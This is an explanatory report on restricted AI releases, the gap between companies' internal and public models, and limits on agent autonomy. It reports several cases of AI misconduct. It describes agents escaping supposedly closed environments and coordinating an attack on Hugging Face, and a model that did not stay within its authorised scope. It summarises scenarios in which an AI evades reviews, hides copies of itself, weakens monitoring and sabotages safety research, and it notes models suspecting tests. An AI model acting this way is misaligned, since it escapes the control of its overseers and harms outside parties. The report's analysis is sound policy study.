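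On 9 June, about 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview, the public got Fable 5, a reduced version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards would pass requests to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and would sometimes be triggered by harmless requests.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. According to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026), the government reportedly acted after Amazon gave it a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to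 read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had seen this turn up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the jailbreak was, because the government's letter gave no details and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

The suspension was short. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The restored Fable 5 handed some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8, RANE noted, so it was slightly weaker than before.

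Anthropic initially restricted access to give defenders a temporary head start. It has since loosened the restrictions but still keeps separate versions for vetted users and the general public. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, Fable is available to all users, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), although Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without going through the verification programme. On 30 November Anthropic opened the model to verified US public-sector defenders,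 according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

That summer, officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those that had prompted the order against Anthropic, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split it into restricted tiers, Nolan reports. GPT-5.6 Sol was out by late July. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models.

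The release of GPT-6 Astra combined all four kinds of restriction. OpenAI delayed the model in August for more safety testing. On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. Other users could ask Astra to review code for security, but not to create exploits (working attacks on a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The staggered rollout annoyed users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

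On 5 November OpenAI put stronger hacking abilities into a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber. A limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the part of the programme for simulated attacks, got it first. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Jailbreaking Astra would therefore no longer give an attacker the best hacking model OpenAI offers.

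### Whether real-world use sets the pace

Restricting release makes more sense than slowing research if AI affects the world mainly through people's use of it. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025.

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An agent that books travel will meet situations its developers did not foresee, and it often has to learn to handle them while doing real tasks inside organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to suffer the mistakes. The consequences of errors also matter. Narayanan finds AI research tools more useful than shopping agents because a research tool only writes a report, while a shopping agent takes actions that can do more harm if they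 are wrong. Whatever happens inside AI companies, he expects the effects on everyone else to be gradual.

He also thinks this exposure makes AI safer, because if weak models spread first, people can build defences that improve as the models do. If a safeguard keeps every model contained for years and then fails, society has to deal with a very strong model without practice.

For the same reason, he would rather protect specific weak points than slow AI research. He suggests guarding against engineered diseases by screening orders for the materials and checking customers' identities, and he calls a pause in AI development one of the least effective remedies. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He conceded that some version of a pause could then be warranted, provided it would keep the capability from attackers.

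Cotra's main reply is that companies may not need customers to get the experience. They could train a model on games, code, simulations and their internal work, and the skills might transfer to messier tasks. She imagines that 10 million practice rounds on video games could cut the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. That would weaken Narayanan's argument, because a company would probably need a mass-market product to collect 10 million examples but could buy 10,000 from a few law firms.

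She also suspects that unreliable agents lack only one or two key abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once those reach human level, agents might become reliable without long trials in the field. A company that had used AI almost entirely for its own research could then apply a very flexible system to the outside world, and earlier products would not have prepared people for it. She is also not sure that gradual exposure would produce adequate defences, because misaligned AI systems might cooperate against people instead of keeping each other in check.

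Narayanan said he would change many of his views if companies turned out to be giving AI broad internal responsibility, such as leading teams, making procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's AI development is partial evidence of this, but it is limited to research under human supervision.

AI models have also quickly become better at practical work. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier. This fits Cotra's view better than Narayanan's. But the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from simulations and how much from customers' work, and Fable 5.2 still fails most of the projects.

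Developers seem to learn about safety from both internal use and public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI monitors customers' agents for misaligned behaviour with a system developed from one it first used on its own agents. The company also builds some of its hardest safety tests from real customer conversations. Developers can therefore learn some of what public release would show them through internal use, but OpenAI's engineers are unlikely to use a model in all the ways that hundreds of millions of people do.

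### How OpenAI's gradual releases have changed

OpenAI was an early advocate of learning through gradual release. In February 2019 it published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It then published larger versions while it looked for signs of misuse, and released the full model that November. In 2023 Altman argued that a series of steadily stronger releases would give people and governments time to understand AI and adapt to it, which a sudden transition would not.

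OpenAI still used this argument in spring 2026. According to the summary *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, one of the three principles behind its programme for security professionals was "iterative deployment", which meant using models in the real world, then improving their resistance to jailbreaks and adjusting which requests they refuse. But at this stage of the release, only verified defenders, numbering in the thousands, had access.

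In 2019, everyone eventually got the same model, but what people get now depends on who they are, and some may never get the full model. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it considers potentially high-risk. Gradual release also starts earlier than it used to. Astra models must pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff can use them, followed by a period of restricted internal use before more staff get them as coding agents.

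### What a delay buys

A delay mainly gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 unknown flaws in widely used software. Partners with early access fix a tenth of the remaining flaws in their own software each week, while flaws in other people's software stay unfixed until the public release.

| Head start | Flaws left if partners' software contains 60% of them | Flaws left if partners' software contains 90% |
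|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 weeks | 794 | 690 |
| 8 weeks | 658 | 487 |
| 16 weeks | 511 | 267 |
| 32 weeks | 421 | 131 |

Each extra week of delay helps less than the one before. An eight-week delay with broad coverage leaves fewer flaws unfixed than a 16-week delay with narrow coverage, so Anthropic's decision to invite another 150 organisations may have been worth more than a longer wait with the original partners. But every added partner creates another opportunity for a leak. The partners' head start also ends early if a rival releases a similar model, especially one that anyone can download and modify.

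The next model then finds flaws that the last one missed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to fix flaws found by successive Claude models. One of its engineers told Anthropic that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber also found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. Defenders have made progress, but they will probably need a new head start with each much stronger model.

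Restrictions can also hurt the defenders they are supposed to help. Many defenders complained in August that frontier models kept refusing their requests. By November, some security researchers said that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download a free model and remove its safeguards. Vetted access solves this only for defenders who can pass the vetting and then get the functions they need.

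### What a delay gives up

People also lose the benefits of the model while they wait. Releasing a reduced version can still deny some users many of those benefits. For example, Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. A biologist can apply for Mythos, but the application takes effort, and someone who has never used the model may not know how much it would help them.

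A larger group of users also finds faults that testers miss. Before Fable 5 was released, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that worked broadly. The narrow jailbreak that reportedly led to the government's order came to light within three days of release. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing partner and might have found the problem without a public release.

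Tests before release may also be getting less informative. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If so, a longer delay for the same kinds of tests would reveal less than one might expect from its length, and a company would learn more from monitored use by a limited group.

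*Beware delaying public deployment*, a personal view from one writer at the AI Futures Project, argues that giving a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release. Outside researchers and officials can study the model, but the public doesn't see how capable AI has become, and fewer people can notice and defend against new kinds of misuse. The writer tentatively believes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, and does not consider the model a significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic was concerned about serious cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, including harm well short of a global catastrophe, so part of the disagreement is about how much harm justifies a delay.

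A company can avoid part of this loss by releasing a reduced public version, which blocks a few dangerous functions but lets people try most of what the new model can do. This works only if the company can recognise a dangerous request. For example, a program's owner and a thief may use identical wording to ask the model to find flaws in the code.

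## How slowing release alone can hide a rise in capability

A company that finishes a model in March and releases it in July has four months to use the model itself. The model might help the company's researchers finish a better one in June. The company keeps that one internal until October, and by then it has helped to build a third. People outside see a new release every few months and may think progress is steady, although the company already has something stronger each time. If research speeds up, outsiders find out months later. If the company also skips a release, they see two generations of progress at once.

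*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release, because how a company uses its best model today affects which models the public gets later, and when. A rule that restricts only release therefore doesn't limit the internal use that helps produce the next model.

The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* makes the fullest case against such rules. Its main concern is that a safety check just before release comes too late if the company has already handed its research over to an earlier model.

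In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5. By December, Agent-5 is a misaligned superintelligence that company and government leaders defer to. It first kills people in 2030, when it is far too late to intervene. Nobody acts effectively, partly because only the leading company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion, and the public models are months behind. This report tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

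### How large the gap gets

If a company releases every model after the same delay, the public always has what the company had one delay ago. The internal-public gap is the progress made in between:

gap = rate of progress × delay

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capability index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a four-month delay produces a gap of five points. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by eight points on average, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those open models were about four months behind, for which the same calculation gives only five points. The actual gap was larger presumably because real progress comes in jumps, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

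If progress becomes three times as fast, the same four-month delay produces a 15-point gap, nearly twice the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In the table, the speed-up begins in month 0, when the company's best model scores 100. The last two columns show a different policy, in which a regulator lets the public models improve by only 10 points a year.

| Month | Best internal model | Public model, four months behind | Gap | Public model, 10 points a year | Gap |
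|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 107.5 | 97.5 | 10 | 96.7 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 115 | 100 | 15 | 98.3 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 122.5 | 107.5 | 15 | 100 | 22.5 |
| 12 | 145 | 130 | 15 | 105 | 40 |
| 24 | 190 | 175 | 15 | 115 | 75 |

With the fixed delay, public scores keep rising at the old rate for four months, because the company finished those models before the speed-up began. Meanwhile, the gap triples. Someone who tests only public models could not detect the change before month 4, and would probably need several more releases to tell a new trend from one unusually good model.

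Under the fixed delay, the gap then stays at 15 points while the speed is constant. If research keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing, because each four-month period contains more progress than the last. Under the 10-point policy, the gap grows without limit even at a constant speed. It grows by the difference between the two rates, which is 35 points a year in the table and would still be five points a year if the company had never sped up.

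If the company releases every model four months late, the public still gets the same sequence, with steps of the same size. The steps get bigger if the company skips some models. For example, if each internal model is six points better than the last and the company releases every third one, each public model is 18 points better than the last.

### Why a company might release less

Companies may keep their best models to themselves even if nobody asks them to. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 paper by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two commercial reasons. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers. A model that could do their jobs could give the company the equivalent of tens of millions of researchers instead of hundreds, which might be worth far more than the income from selling access. Second,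 rivals could use a released model, so a company that expects the winner of the race to take the whole market has a reason to withhold it and even to hide that it exists.

The company Safe Superintelligence has said its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it will very probably not release any models it builds before that.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would publicly release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would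 depend on things like company culture or government intervention.

Preserving a competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews as a reason for keeping models internal, and limited compute came up in ten. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute spent on AI research might replace $1 million in salaries. The most common reason to expect public release was money, which also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue to get it.

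We can't learn much about AI researchers in general from these answers. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them were recruited through personal contacts or recommendations, partly because they might have thought deeply about the subject. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the vote count.

A company could also withhold its best model while releasing a new one every few months. One of the researchers expected labs to train a large model, keep it private, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. The public would keep getting new models, but they would always be weaker than the ones inside the labs.

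### What could happen unseen

In one of two scenarios that Stix and colleagues describe, an AI system gains power inside the company that built it. The company tells it to improve AI research, and the system soon cuts the cost of training to a third. The impressed developers give it more resources and less supervision. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Each time it gets round one of these obstacles, it progresses faster and earns a reward, so evading people becomes a habit. Eventually it might hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring and sabotage safety research that could expose it or its successors.

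In the other scenario, the power goes to an executive and a few trusted researchers who have sole access to the company's next model. They use it to write persuasive messages, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes, perhaps for harmless purposes at first. In the extreme case they stage a coup, which would once have required many human conspirators. IFP also lists the gap between internal and public models as a cause of power concentration, and gives advantages in hacking and persuasion as examples, though it calls these risks speculative.

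Both scenarios depend on outsiders failing to notice in time. Stix and colleagues point out that governments can usually infer a big advance from chip purchases or data centre construction. An intelligence explosion driven by better software might need neither, so outsiders might see no warning.

To show how fast this could go, they imagine an AI that triples the rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency. Their calculation describes a doubling, because efficiency goes from improving threefold a year to ninefold, which is two ordinary years of progress in one. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold improvement each year. With a four-month release delay, the company would be ahead of the public by eight months of progress at the old pace if its speed doubled, and by a year if it tripled.

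More ordinary risks also grow when a company keeps a strong model internal for longer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists theft of the model and misuse by employees, and notes that tests before release do little about theft. A stolen model is worth more to a criminal if defenders have nothing similar. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), employees may also have access to versions that lack the safety filters in the customer version.

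The July attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim that could notice it, but there would be no such victim if an agent tampered only with its developer's own monitoring.

### The gaps so far

There seems to be no regular public record of when companies begin using each model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* estimates that a company's most capable systems are typically used internally for weeks or months before release. It says this period has probably become shorter for recent models, though its exact length is often unknown. California's SB 53 requires companies to provide quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks of internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists these among the non-public reports to regulators.

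The delay between building a model and releasing it varies a lot. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*. An Anthropic employee has said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release.

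The dates are clearest for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks when the company published a 244-page system card for it on 7 April. Until then, outsiders had no official description of the model. Anthropic published the card without releasing the model to the public, a step that the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* calls unusual. Fable 5 reached the public 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began.

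The 15-week delay was a little over half as long as GPT-4's six months, but the gap in capability may have been about as large. If Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, as METR estimates, those 15 weeks brought as much progress as about 28 weeks at the old pace. The comparison is rough, partly because GPT-4 came from a different company, but it shows why a trend towards shorter delays would not be enough to establish that the capability gap is shrinking.

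Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. OpenAI's newest public model was therefore behind its best internal one within a week of release, though one mathematical result can't show how far behind it was on other kinds of work.

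The announcement is also evidence against complete secrecy. A company that wanted to hide its progress would not have publicised the proof, and several researchers told Field and colleagues that labs leak and like to boast about their capabilities. Outsiders may often know that a better model exists without being able to use or test it.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the product of pretraining, for further training, so most of the capability survived the cancellation. If OpenAI fixes the behaviour and builds on that base, the next public model could combine the gains of GPT-6.1 with its own, making a larger single jump than if the two models had been released separately.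 How much larger depends on how quickly the further training proceeds.

METR's trend, which relies heavily on unreleased Anthropic models, is steep, while Epoch AI's trend for public models is steady. This contrast is the closest thing to an observed hidden rise. Based on the table, an acceleration would produce such a contrast in its first months, but a single jump at Mythos could also explain it. Testing the same models after release, on tests that Anthropic did not design, would help show which explanation is right, but only after the release delay.

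### Whether lost revenue would slow research

One reply is that a company can't hold back its products for long and still afford the research, which is probably true. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year and that no model since has led for much more than three months. A model held back for four months could lose its lead before anyone can buy it, unless the company's rivals wait too.

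But the loss would take time to affect the researchers. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The company would have to pay for most of that computing whether or not it released its newest model. If customers used less of it during a delay, researchers could use more. A delay of a few months might therefore speed research up slightly, and the company would then be under pressure to start selling again to cover its bills.

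Lost revenue also can't close the gap by itself. If it slowed progress from 15 points a year to 12, a four-month delay would still leave a gap of four points. The reply is therefore a better reason to expect companies to avoid long delays than to think such delays are harmless.

### Whether a few outsiders are enough

A company can show a model to officials and independent experts before releasing it. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that labs share their models with a standards body for review up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition for selling models in the US. Marcus welcomed the idea in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*.

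A thirty-day review would widen the gap only slightly, by about one point at the current rate and four points at three times that rate. But reviewers would not learn much about the gap from it. If a company uses each model internally for four months before release, reviewers would first see it after three months. By then, at the faster rate, the company's best model would be about 11 points better than the one under review. Reviewers would never see a model that the company did not intend to release.

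Evaluators would learn much more if they had access from the start of internal use, as METR's stay at Anthropic suggests. This could give a government several months' warning of an acceleration. It would do less about the imbalance of power, because a small group of evaluators who know how strong a model is can't use it to defend every hospital or software firm.

### Whether release helps rivals more

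Delaying release also keeps the new model away from rival developers. The AI Futures Project writer accepts that helping rivals brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's lead, but guesses that the benefits of release outweigh these harms.

When the leading company delays releasing a model, its rivals can't use it in their research, but the company still can. The most capable model in the world would therefore arrive no later, though fewer companies would have something close to it. Someone who mainly fears many reckless developers might accept that trade, but it looks much worse to someone who fears a single company far ahead of everyone else.

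The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a sequence close to the one that the AI Futures Project writer fears. Bostrom (2026) examines when to develop superintelligence from the point of view of people already alive, for whom waiting is dangerous because they will otherwise die. In many of his models, the best strategy is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

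A pause at that stage could be very valuable to safety researchers, who could study the actual system instead of a weaker predecessor. But if the company used the system to build a successor during the pause, the system might be obsolete by the time the researchers finished studying it. Bostrom's strategy therefore seems safest if the pause covers the company's internal AI research as well as customer access.

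### Whether a delay leads to stronger limits

A release delay could also be a first step toward earlier oversight. Governments can regulate products more easily than research, and officials who get used to testing models before release may ask to see them earlier. The AI Futures Project writer considers this very possible, and asks people who support delays for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

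There are some signs of movement in that direction. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have delayed some internal use, though probably not development. Amodei's November principles also extend mandatory risk assessments to training and internal use.

A delay can also weaken the pressure for stronger limits. Many voters and politicians judge AI by the products they can try, and a delay keeps those products behind the frontier. If progress starts to speed up while they are looking at models from four months earlier, the case for acting will seem weaker than it is. Officials could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report when they start using a stronger model internally.

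## Limiting the autonomy and authority of AI agents

A company could also release a new model to everyone but limit how long agents built on it may work without approval, which actions they may take, or how many may run at once.

Suppose a firm has ten agents that pay its suppliers. Each can make 20 payments an hour of up to $500, and a clerk checks their work every two hours. If all ten malfunction just after a check, they can lose at most $200,000 before the next one. Halving any one of the time between checks, the payment limit or the number of agents would halve the maximum loss. The firm can therefore partly make up for loosening one by tightening another, although only the payment limit rules out a single $50,000 mistake. This assumes that agents can do only what they have permission to do, which was not always true in 2026.

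### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do without people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. A later example is the levels of driving automation, which regulators and carmakers use.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. Its example is an agent that helps someone understand how generative AI has affected the US economy, using the same model and tools at every level.

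| Level | User's role | How the agent works on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views, and the user can request changes but not take over |
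| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The user on this scale can be another AI agent, so an agent could rank at level 2 because it constantly consults a second agent, with no person involved. A rule meant to slow AI research would have to require human approval.

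Feng and colleagues treat an agent's tools separately, under the term agency, which roughly corresponds to authority. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. For example, a clerk's approval makes a mistaken payment less likely but no easier to recover.

Researchers disagree about whether autonomy can be limited while capability rises. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that AI reaches higher levels of autonomy as it becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues reply that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can still be designed to stop before every action, and a weak one can run alone if its task is simple. If they are right, a regulator could limit autonomy without restricting research.

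"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body would test the agent on a set of tasks, first without human help and then with increasing help until it passed. An agent that waits for approval should fail the first round because nobody is there to give it. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and working environment, so the developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a new tool.

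### Proposals to withhold full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale based on how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, it chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code.

By that description, today's coding agents belong at the top. But Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude a coding agent in a closed environment. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the same coding agent could be at any level from 1 to 5. A ban on full autonomy could affect millions of programmers or almost nobody, depending on the definition.

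Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and marketing material on agents and considered how more autonomy would affect values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy, but so do many risks, partly because a series of individually harmless steps can together cause harm. They saw no clear benefit in the final move to full autonomy. They also cited a 1980 incident in which US computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. Their argument relies on judgement and historical analogy, since they did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

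Feng and colleagues think the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two possible exceptions. One is a task so complicated that people would make the result worse by intervening. The other is an agent working in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The second exception has looked weaker since the summer of 2026, when agents got out of environments that were supposed to be closed and targeted Hugging Face, among others.

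In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would allow high autonomy in some systems. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality (the range of things a system can do) and high intelligence (how well it does them). He wants to prevent systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. "Tool AI" would lack at least one of the three. For example, a system that designs drugs could be extremely intelligent but narrow, and a brilliant general assistant could work under constant supervision.

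Aguirre proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, enforced partly by security features in the chips, rather than relying on developers to choose the right settings. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability. This would give companies a financial reason to keep an agent supervised, but only if they expect to pay more in damages than they would earn from letting it run alone.

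In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose AI that doesn't act at all. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them, with an estimate of its own uncertainty. Scientists could use it in their research, and it could also judge whether an ordinary agent's proposed action is too dangerous to allow.

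Someone could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could query the model for the action that would best achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The model's operators would have to prevent this, so even a model without goals needs limits on how people connect it to other software.

### Approvals, credentials, budgets and copies

Most companies choose something between constant supervision and full autonomy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. The agent can wait for approval before every consequential action, act and then show a person the result before continuing, or run freely until something such as sensitive data or an irreversible action triggers a check.

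People can rarely check everything agents do. Suppose a firm runs 100 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to review an action. Reviewing all of them would take more than 400 full-time staff. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public service for developers appeared irreversible. If the firm reviewed only that share, three or four people could handle the 800 reviews a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of selective review, with checks matched to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

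People who approve hundreds of similar requests tend to stop reading them. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), reviews get worse when requests are too frequent or reviewers are short of time. If approval becomes a formality, the agent in effect has a higher level of autonomy than the company's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. The company can also slip seriously wrong proposals into the queue, blocked from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers approve.

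Narrow credentials require less human attention. An agent with read-only access to a customer database can't delete records, even if its supervisor is inattentive. A company can also give an agent a password for one task and withdraw it afterwards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced its systems' permanent access and tightened network restrictions after the Hugging Face attack.

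Each running copy of an agent uses compute, so a spending limit also restricts how many copies can run and for how long. Clymer and colleagues suggest compute limits on experiments as one safeguard against agents that misuse a developer's compute. But a fixed dollar budget becomes less restrictive as AI work gets cheaper. If the cost of a given amount of AI work fell 73-fold in a year, as Ruiloba Portilla estimated for one set of tests, a $100 budget would then buy work that costs $7,300 today.

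A cap on running copies is useful mainly when agents can work together. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. A lower cap would have made the group smaller, but nobody knows how many agents the attack needed. A fixed cap also allows more total work as models improve, because each agent can do more.

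### How much autonomy agents get in practice

Anthropic's study is the most detailed look at how people use these settings. It covers interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million actions on its service for developers.

In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy doesn't simply follow capability, although the product and its users also changed during those months.

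By default, users have to approve each action. New users switched off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the product about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That is probably a sensible way to supervise code that can be reverted, but a poor one for bank transfers.

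Claude Code also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that training can produce some useful caution, but how often it stopped doesn't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

On the developer service, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so supervision was least common where mistakes might be hardest to spot. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and could often see only part of a customer's system. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share that are irreversible may not be as low in medicine or finance.

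Agents have needed less help over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged these sessions. Even if its judgements were accurate, about a quarter of the sessions still failed or needed human help.

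### When human approval slows research

Limits on the AI agents that do a company's research can greatly affect how fast it develops its next model, but limits on its customers' agents have little direct effect.

If agents take over part of a project, the time that people need for the rest restricts how fast the whole can go. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (people's share + agents' share / agents' speed)

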